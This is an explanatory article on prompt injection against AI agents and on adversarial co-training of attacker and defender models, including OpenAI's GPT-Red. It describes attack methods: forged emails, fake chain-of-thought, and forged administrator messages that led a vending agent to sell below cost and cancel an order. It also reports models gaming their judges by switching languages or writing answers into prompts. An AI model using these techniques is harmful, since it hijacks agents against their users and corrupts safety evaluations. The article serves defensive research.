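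The gate is only as reliable as its test. If the team measures a recall of 90% on 200 attacks, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a filter that has become slightly worse could easily pass. If the team submits many candidates, some will also pass by luck. The test should include both old and new attacks, or the gate will miss a filter that has stopped catching attacks it used to catch.

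Bolloju reports that the agents found attacks that the filter had confidently rated harmless and that the usual offline measurements had hidden. But they also produced many false findings, which people had to sort through.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

All these loops are meant to make the system harder to fool. The main rival approach is to assume that someone will fool it anyway and to limit the damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out this view two weeks before OpenAI's post, in a piece by David C, one of its technical directors. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that engineers have largely solved.

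SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field on a web page, such as the one for a name, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which carries it out. A site can prevent this by sending its own commands separately from what users type, so that the database never treats a user's text as a command.

A language model has no such separation, because it receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

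David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix such a program. He argues that with a language model they should instead plan for the confusion to happen and restrict what the model can do using ordinary software, which doesn't follow injected instructions. If a system could not tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

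He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Under this rule, the agent couldn't have sent the resignation letter, however persuasive the injection.

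*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) turns the same principle into several agent designs. In each design, once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. This restriction means the agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide meaningful guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models.

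CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known design of this kind, and David C lists it among the first major publications on the approach. It divides the agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed. The second extracts information from the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracking where each piece of information came from and checking every action against a set of rules before carrying it out.

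For the out-of-office request, the program might look up the user's holiday dates, write a reply and switch it on. An email in the inbox can't add a step that writes to the chief executive, because the model that chose the steps never received the email. This guarantee holds even if the models are easy to fool, so it doesn't weaken as attackers improve. Adversarial training has not produced a similar guarantee for a language model.

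However, the guarantee covers only actions, and an injection may still corrupt the information they use. If the program takes the holiday dates from an email, whoever wrote the email can change them. A rule could keep strangers' text out of the automatic reply, but someone has to think of that rule and write it. A rule that is too strict will also block legitimate work or keep interrupting the user for approval. CaMeL also has trouble with a request such as "Do whatever my manager's email asks", because nobody can plan the steps before opening the email.

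This is a serious drawback for a product like Atlas, whose selling point is that it can do almost anything a person can do in a browser. OpenAI accepts much of the NCSC's diagnosis. Its post compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to leave the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check carefully before confirming an email or a purchase. A user who read the resignation letter before approving it would have stopped the attack, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

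The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a developer should rely on each approach. The case for fixed limits is stronger where a mistake would be serious or irreversible, because an attack nobody has thought of can still defeat a retrained model. Standing adversaries are most useful for the actions an agent must remain free to take. They can also look for gaps in the limits, such as a missing rule about the automatic reply.

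David C also recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed attempts may expose them, unless they have practised on their own account.

### What European law requires

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The article does not specify how often developers must test.

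The Act's explanatory text is a little clearer. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, developers should evaluate their models "in particular" before first putting them on the market, and should assess and reduce systemic risks continuously. The details are in a code of practice from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Other developers must show compliance in another way.

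The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets the following timetable:

| When | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| At chosen points throughout the model's life, such as after a certain time or amount of training | Lighter evaluations, which can be automatic |
| Before the model goes on the market | A full risk assessment, including whether the safeguards hold up against attacks such as jailbreaks |
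| Before releasing a change that undermines the earlier assessment | Another full assessment, reusing the parts that still apply |
| While the model is on the market | Monitoring, for example through user reports or rewards for people who find faults |
| At least every six months, for the developer's most capable models | An updated report to the EU's AI Office, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed |

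So a single test before release is not enough, but the code doesn't require a developer to keep an adversary running. A company could repeat a similar set of attacks at each of these points. It would have some trouble defending a weak set, because the code also requires state-of-the-art methods and testers who are at least as good as likely misusers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. After the results of 2025, it is hard to see how fixed attacks alone could meet that standard.

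The code applies to models rather than finished products such as Atlas, but developers must consider how a product might use the model. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large numbers of people. A technique for hijacking millions of browser agents at once might count as a systemic risk, though a single unwanted resignation is unlikely to.

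The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

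### What people still do

The loops automate the search for attacks and much of the repair, but people still decide what to search for. Someone at OpenAI had to decide that a forged resignation was a harm worth looking for. Huang and colleagues chose the ten flaws, and a person has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable in a release gate. If nobody thinks of a type of harm, the attacker gets no reward for causing it and the judge does not detect it.

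Microsoft's AI red team came to a similar conclusion after testing more than 100 of the company's products. In lessons published in 2025, it recommended automation to broaden testing but found that people remained essential. Judging whether an answer about medicine or weapons is dangerous takes an expert. Someone who knows a language and its culture may recognise an insult or threat that a translated test would miss. Human judgement is also needed to assess whether a chatbot has responded well to a user in distress.

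No company employs experts in every such subject and region. In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance to bring in outside experts. Siva Kumar (2026) writes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that the alliance works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and improve the company's tests.

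## 2025–2026: training attacker and defender language models together

After four rounds of MART, the attacker found too few failures for the training to continue. From 2025, researchers used reinforcement learning to train both models together, so every improvement in one changed what the other had to learn. This is called co-training, or self-play when a single model plays both sides. Early experiments used small open models, and OpenAI later applied the approach at production scale with GPT-Red.

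### Why a fixed opponent stops teaching

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker should learn too. If an attacker only ever knows ten tricks, for example, a defender that resists all ten earns the same reward on every attempt, so training can't improve it further.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared training on a fixed set of prompts with training against an attacker that kept learning. They used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The model trained on fixed prompts soon answered nearly all of them safely, but 51% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public collection, still worked on it, compared with 74% before training. When the model was trained against the learning attacker, 27% worked.

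*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* makes a closer comparison, because both of its defenders trained against an attacking model. Training against an attacker that learned only to format its prompts correctly cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 16.6%. Training against one that also learned to attack better cut it to 8.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came without the attacker learning to attack better.

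Attackers also learn less from a fixed opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against an unchanging defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With a defender that kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker alone, with no reward for variety. Its attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time against a weakly protected model and 0.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker trained with a learning defender and a reward for variety succeeded 85.4% and 6.6% of the time against the same two models.

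### What each side is paid for

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a round of the game goes like this:

1. The program draws a request from a pool that is half harmful and half harmless. A harmful one might ask for software that deletes government files, and a harmless one for software that reads public ones.
2. The attacker rewrites the request. It makes a harmful request look innocent and a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request is for.
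3. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the original.
4. A judge decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The program turns these labels into rewards and updates the model.

The defender gains or loses one amount for a safe or harmful answer, and another for refusing or answering in the right cases. If both amounts are 1, its total reward is:

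| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 2 | – |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests averages 2. Without the reward for refusing correctly, both would average 1, and the defender would have no incentive to answer harmless requests. The attacker receives the opposite of these rewards, so it also gains when it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request. It receives a smaller reward for preserving each request's original intent, so that the defender continues to receive both kinds.

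*Be Your Own Red Teamer* describes a game without this protection. All its training requests are harmful, and the defender earns the full reward for refusing, so the reward itself does not discourage it from refusing every request.

Even with the second reward, a defender can become too cautious. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, training Llama 3.1 8B with the AdvGame method reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. The team thinks the Llama attacker was too weak to write enough difficult harmless requests.

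The game's rewards are also a poor measure of the quality of ordinary conversation. A judge preferred Qwen2.5-14B's answers to GPT-4o's 37% of the time before self-play, but only 21% afterwards. Liu and colleagues restored the rate to 38% by also training the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary prompts, but this raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27% to 37%.

### Three designs

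Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles and gives it a different instruction for each. This saves memory. Training takes 44% to 48% longer than training a defender alone. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* objects that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A user might get the model to act as the attacker by imitating the attacker's instruction.

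AdvGame therefore trains separate attacker and defender models. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender writes two answers to each. A judge compares the answers in pairs, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. On harmful requests, the judge prefers deflection, where the defender stays friendly and offers related but safe information.

In AdvGame, the attacker wins when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. These goals are not the exact opposite of the defender's. If they were, the attacker could also win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

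*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's AdvGRPO, which also uses two models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. Then the two take turns, with one frozen while the other trains for ten steps. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One in both roles | Two | Two |
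| When they learn | Together | Together | In turns of ten steps |
| What the judge returns | Yes-or-no labels | The better of two answers | Scores from 0 to 1 |
| Harmless requests the defender sees | Plain and disguised | Disguised | Plain |

### A group-normalised reward

A reward of 0.3 may be good for a hard request and poor for an easy one. AdvGRPO uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same request:

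$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $\hat A_i$, is called the advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes four versions of a request and earns 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4. The differences from it are 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and their squares average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The advantages are

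$$1.67,\quad -0.33,\quad -0.33,\quad -1.00$$

If all four attempts earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, and AdvGRPO sets every advantage to zero. A defender that blocks every attack in a group therefore learns nothing from that group.

The attacker also receives a score for the prompt itself, which measures whether it is coherent, follows the assigned strategy and keeps to the original request. This score has half the weight of the attack reward. Suppose the four prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. If AdvGRPO added the two rewards before normalising, the advantages would be 1.69, −0.37, −0.37 and −0.94. The prompt scores would hardly matter, because they vary much less than the attack rewards. AdvGRPO instead normalises each kind of reward separately and then adds them, which gives 0.96, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.29. The first prompt, which succeeded but has the lowest prompt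 score, now gets a smaller boost. A final step rescales these sums across the whole training batch.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that, at an equilibrium of a simplified version of their game, the defender answers every prompt safely. In this version, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. The attacker gets the opposite. The proof is by contradiction:

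1. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe answer from the defender at equilibrium.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward is −1.
3. By refusing everything, the defender would get at least 0. It could therefore do better by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

"Safe" here means the judge rates the answer safe. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, and it does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Two learners can cycle instead of converging, as the spam filter and the spammer did in 2004. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* tries to prevent this by storing past failures and replaying them, prioritizing those the model handles worst or has revisited least.

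AdvGame's equilibrium is weaker because both models pay a penalty for moving away from their starting points. For a prompt $x$, the best defender gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, lowering an answer's reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, but not impossible. This ideal defender also knows what the original request was, whereas a real one has to infer it from the attacker's version.

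In practice, training left models well short of complete safety. By the end of self-play, Liu and colleagues' defenders gave safe answers to nearly all their own attackers' prompts. But X-Teaming, an outside program that attacks over several turns, still succeeded on 80% of 50 harmful requests to the 7B model when given ten attack plans per request, down from 88% before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training when the attacker's reward levels off. That could mean the game has reached an equilibrium, or only that the attacker has stopped finding better attacks.

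### Comparing the three methods

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare all three methods on Qwen2.5-7B. They list an attack success rate on HarmBench of 18.8% for the untrained model, 16.8% for Self-RedTeam, and 4.7% for both AdvGame and AdvGRPO with a 14B attacker. However, they took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper, which used a different judge and measured 31.6% for the same untrained model. The comparison therefore understates how much Self-RedTeam reduced the attack success rate.

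The table therefore groups the results by the team that measured them. It shows how often attacks succeeded on harmful requests, with one answer per prompt, and how often the model answered harmless requests. DAN prompts are instructions for a model to play a character who can "do anything now". XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Measured by | Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | DAN | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
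|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Untrained | 27.8% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.1% | 48.9% | 22.2% | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | Untrained | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% | 82.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
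| | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame reduced successful attacks on HarmBench by 85%, AdvGRPO with the larger attacker by 75%, and Self-RedTeam by a little under half, each compared with the untrained model in the same set of measurements. AdvGame also did best on WildJailbreak and DAN. Neither AdvGame nor AdvGRPO lost much on XSTest. AdvGRPO's score is about 12 points higher, but the two untrained scores also differ by 13 points.

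Self-RedTeam kept answering almost all the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which are written to look like jailbreaks. AdvGRPO with the larger attacker lost ten points on these requests. A likely reason is that its attacker never disguises harmless requests, so the defender can learn to treat any disguise as a sign of harm.

All the prompts in the table are fixed. HarmBench's attacks, for example, came from a collection prepared against 22 other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders only with fixed prompts, while the other two teams also ran attacks that query the defender. In the AdvGame team's tests, PAIR succeeded on 45.0% of requests against the original model, 37.2% against the Self-RedTeam model and 7.2% against the AdvGame model. Gradient search succeeded on 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3% respectively. AdvGame was designed to resist readable attacks, and it did no better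 than Self-RedTeam against the unreadable ones that gradient search produces. Both attacks were general programs, whereas those that broke most of the 12 defences in 2025 were designed for each defence.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Both AdvGame and AdvGRPO have been through ablations, in which researchers change one part of a method at a time. These are the attack success rates:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
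|---|---|---|---|
| **AdvGRPO, complete** | 4.9% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9% | 30.4% | 27.3% |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| Attacker without earlier training | 7.1% | 32.1% | 29.4% |
| **AdvGame, complete** | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge that scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
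| Training text from the latest weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

AdvGame normally generates its training text with a moving average of each model's recent weights. Removing this average hurt performance the most, probably because each model then adapted too strongly to the other's latest changes.

In AdvGRPO, an attacker without earlier training falls behind the defender because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The figures are averages of three runs, and some results varied widely between runs. Without the attacker's earlier training, the standard deviation on WildJailbreak was 17 points, so the ten-point difference on that benchmark is weak evidence.

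The AdvGame team found GRPO unstable, but all of Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs with it were stable, even when parts of the method were removed. It is not clear what caused the difference.

Replacing AdvGRPO's 7B attacker with a stronger 14B one made the defender safer on WildJailbreak, where the attack success rate fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but barely changed the result on DAN. The defender also refused more harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report one run for each attacker size, so these results are only suggestive.

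A model does not become a good attacker just by losing its safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues had several attackers try HarmBench requests on GPT-4.1:

| Attacker | One turn | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, uncensored | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |

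The uncensored Qwen model did worse than the ordinary one. Willingness to help with an attack evidently doesn't make a model good at getting past another model's defences. But the trained attacker was limited by mode collapse, and presented almost every request as research for a thriller.

### How both sides exploit the judge

Either side can learn to fool the judge instead of beating its opponent. In AdvGRPO's multi-turn training, the attacker often wrote the harmful answer itself instead of getting the defender to write it. The program now gives a prompt no reward for quality if it contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. It also gives the defender no reward when more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, to keep it from evading the judge by switching languages.

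These rules stop only the tricks that someone has thought of. A general warning sign is that rewards rise while results on other tests get worse. When the AdvGame team had the judge score answers one at a time, both players earned higher rewards in validation, yet the attack success rate on HarmBench tripled. A judge with 7 billion parameters also gave higher rewards than one with 32 billion, which the team takes as a possible sign that the models were exploiting the smaller judge. A judge that compares two answers seems harder to exploit than one that scores each answer separately, though the team does not claim this always holds.

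Liu and colleagues checked whether their defender had merely learned to give responses that its judge scored highly. They trained one version with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and its scores from the original judge also improved. Fewer attacks also succeeded in the PAIR and X-Teaming tests, which used separate judges. This is good evidence that the improvement was real, although all these judges could make some of the same mistakes.

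ARES, by Liang and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of failure. The judge may approve a harmful answer that the model would not give, the model may give a harmful answer that the judge catches, or both may fail together. The third is the most serious in training because the model is rewarded for the harmful answer instead of being corrected, so ARES repairs the judge first.

### Training the judge as well

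In TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues train the judge as a third player, taking turns with the attacker and defender. The judge sorts the defender's answers into three classes, and the defender gets a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful answer. The judge then trains on the latest attacks and answers, labelled by a majority vote among several other models.

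After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14B defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. The judges improved less:

| Size of the judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8B | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14B | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The smallest judge was still wrong on 44% of the test answers, and choosing a larger model helped far more than training a small one. The 98.2% accuracy figure is probably too high for difficult cases, because the test set kept only answers on which two labelling methods agreed. The ablations removed the learning defender and the learning judge together, so they do not show how much training the judge helped.

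A learning judge can keep up with new kinds of attack, but if most of the models that supply its labels miss the same kind of harm, the judge learns to miss it too. Tan and colleagues warn that repeated rounds may amplify such errors and recommend outside checks where the stakes are high.

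## July 2026: GPT-Red, OpenAI's large-scale trained attacker

The co-training experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly used small open models and harmful questions. GPT-Red applies the same game to OpenAI's own models and to agents that read email, browse the web and edit code. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it to attack other models. This training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of an OpenAI production model, making it the largest safety training run that any developer has described. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026.

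### What the attacker may change

An attacker in a simulator can cheat by changing things that no outsider could reach. If GPT-Red could rewrite an agent's search tool, for example, it could make the agent do almost anything, and OpenAI would learn little from the result.

GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. A tool response is what an agent gets back when it uses a tool, such as a search result or the body of an email. An unprivileged file might be a market report that the agent has downloaded for a presentation. GPT-Red is not allowed to change the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent.

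GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the text it may change. It can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Most real attackers would have less information, but many could plant more than one message.

Each attack has an assigned goal, such as sending out simulated private data, running an untrusted program or deleting a directory. GPT-Red also practises jailbreaks and direct prompt injections. In a direct injection, the user tries to make the model break the product developer's instructions, for instance by getting it to reveal a PIN it must keep secret.

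### Practising on the defender

GPT-Red has a terminal and a tool that runs the defender. It writes a draft attack to a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the draft in the permitted place, runs the defender, and returns judges' feedback and a record of what the defender did. GPT-Red can then edit a few words in the file and try again.

The terminal also lets GPT-Red write programs that run tests in bulk. In one case, it tried five versions of a message five times each and compared the answers. In another, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly splitting the possible values into groups and finding which group contained it.

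Training made GPT-Red better at using the tool. It succeeded more often than the GPT-5.5 model it started from when both made the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries.

### One round of training

Suppose that a user has asked an assistant to find the time of a dental appointment in their email. A round of training would go like this:

1. The program draws this task, with its conversation and files, and picks one of several defender models.
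2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of an email that the defender is about to read. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send an access key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the practice runs.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
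6. It works out the rewards. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender sends the key, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finding the appointment.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In step 4, a mixture of ordinary programs and language models rejects attacks that break the rules. For example, a tool response may have to be in the right format and below a certain length. Jailbreaks must pass two more checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects prompts that do not look like a plausible conversation. For jailbreaks that pass, the judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so GPT-Red can receive some reward for partial success.

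These checks missed some direct injections in which OpenAI's attackers exploited unclear rules instead of weaknesses in the defender. One developer instruction banned emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Training on such cases teaches a defender about the grader's quirks and nothing about security. An August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes newer versions of these tasks with clearer rules and grading that is harder to exploit.

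### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

Realistic scenarios take a long time to build, and AgentDojo began with only 97 ordinary tasks. OpenAI had a much larger supply because it trains its models on tasks that come with tools, files and a way of checking the result. Wallace and colleagues convert these into adversarial tasks by pausing the defender when it reads text from an outsider, letting the attacker edit that text, and then resuming.

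For example, a request to find a company's refund policy becomes a test of data theft if the attacker is allowed to edit one of the documents the search returns. The program still uses the original check to measure whether the defender found the policy, so a defender that ignored every document would resist the injection but fail the task.

When OpenAI adds tasks to teach a model a new skill, it can convert those into attack scenarios too, so the supply of scenarios grows with the product. The converted tasks cover web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and the custom tools that outside developers connect to OpenAI's models.

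For some attacks, GPT-Red uses an image generator to put an instruction in an image, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned receipt. If the image replaces a document that the user needs, it has to preserve the relevant facts so that the defender can still complete the task.

### Many defenders, learning at the same time

Wallace and colleagues tested whether co-training helps in a smaller experiment on direct injections. They trained a smaller model from the GPT-5 series to defend against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks from an instruction, a fixed model that could also query the defender, and a model that learned along with the defender. The defender improved fastest and became most robust when trained against the attacker that learned. They did not repeat the comparison at GPT-Red's full scale or with agents, so the case for co-training in those settings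 rests on this smaller experiment.

During training, the attacker's success rate rose whenever it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The first attacks were crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, and later ones were more elaborate. Unlike the spam filter of 2004, which kept alternating between two levels, OpenAI's models seem to have made lasting progress. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, and the defender's scores on held-out tests rose fairly steadily.

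In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often suffered mode collapse. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, pushed it to find each model's weaknesses. To check this, the team trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks worked less well on those models, so the attacker had evidently tailored them to their original targets.

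### What GPT-Red could break

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on three kinds of task it had not trained on.

In the first test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the 2025 injection contest. Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded in 84% of them, while people succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5, which didn't have the attack training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query it. So part of GPT-Red's lead comes from querying the target, and the rest from its training.

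The 13% figure for humans is probably an average over individual attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Contestants as a group had broken even the most resistant model in about a third of its scenarios. If so, GPT-Red's attacks are far better than a typical contestant's, but GPT-Red may not be better than the contestants as a group. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

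The second target was a real product. Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation to practise in, then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals:

- Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest it could charge.
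- It ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50.
- It cancelled another customer's order.

The attack used forged details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Its success is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulator can work outside it, though the evidence comes from only one agent, and the simulation closely resembled the live system. An outsider might not have such an accurate simulation.

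In the third test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what they had learned from the others. The team ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The agent used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so the result may not hold for stronger targets.

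One of the most effective types of attack was fake chain-of-thought, in which the planted text imitates the reasoning that OpenAI's models write out as they work. The defender then treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached, and acts on it. OpenAI needs GPT-Red to find the weaknesses that outsiders will find, and outside researchers independently discovered this one at about the same time.

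### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished training, so GPT-5.6 learned from a highly trained attacker that was no longer learning. OpenAI had already trained models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the accompanying post.

For one test, Wallace and colleagues ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and measured how often it worked. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. If four attacks worked 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, GPT-5.6 would train on the first two and face the last two in the test. This split tests whether the model can learn from easy attacks to resist hard ones. With a random split, it could do well just by handling attacks as strong as those it had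 already seen.

They also held out one data set from each broad type of task, and the whole field of agentic coding. On these held-out attacks, data sets and domains, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose during training to between 50% and 89%. Some test cases had wrong or ambiguous labels, so even a perfect defender might score below 100%, but close to half of the attacks still worked on the hardest of these tests.

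The other tests gave much lower attack success rates:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, data sets and domains | Mostly GPT-Red | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Contest scenarios with new attacks | GPT-Red, able to query the target | 3.77% of attempts |
| Contest scenarios with the original attacks | People, attacking earlier models | 0% |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
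| Fake chain-of-thought | An attacker that specialised in it | 4.1%, down from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |

The figures of 3.77% and 0.05% are for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions. The 3.77% comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), while Wallace and colleagues give it as below 4%. The 0% is the figure after a human check found that the judge had wrongly counted one attack as a success.

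GPT-5.6's robustness did not come from refusing tasks. Wallace and colleagues report that its ordinary abilities were unaffected, and they also tested whether it refused legitimate requests too often.

### One attempt or one scenario

The 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 and the 3.77% against GPT-5.6 don't show that attacks have become more than 20 times less successful, because they measure different things. The first is the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, while the second is the number of successes divided by the number of queries to the defender. An attacker that fails on 25 queries in every scenario and succeeds on the 26th breaks 100% of scenarios, but its success rate per query is only 1 in 26, or 3.8%. If all the successes came from a few easy scenarios, the same average could mean that GPT-5.6 resisted the attacks in nearly all the others.

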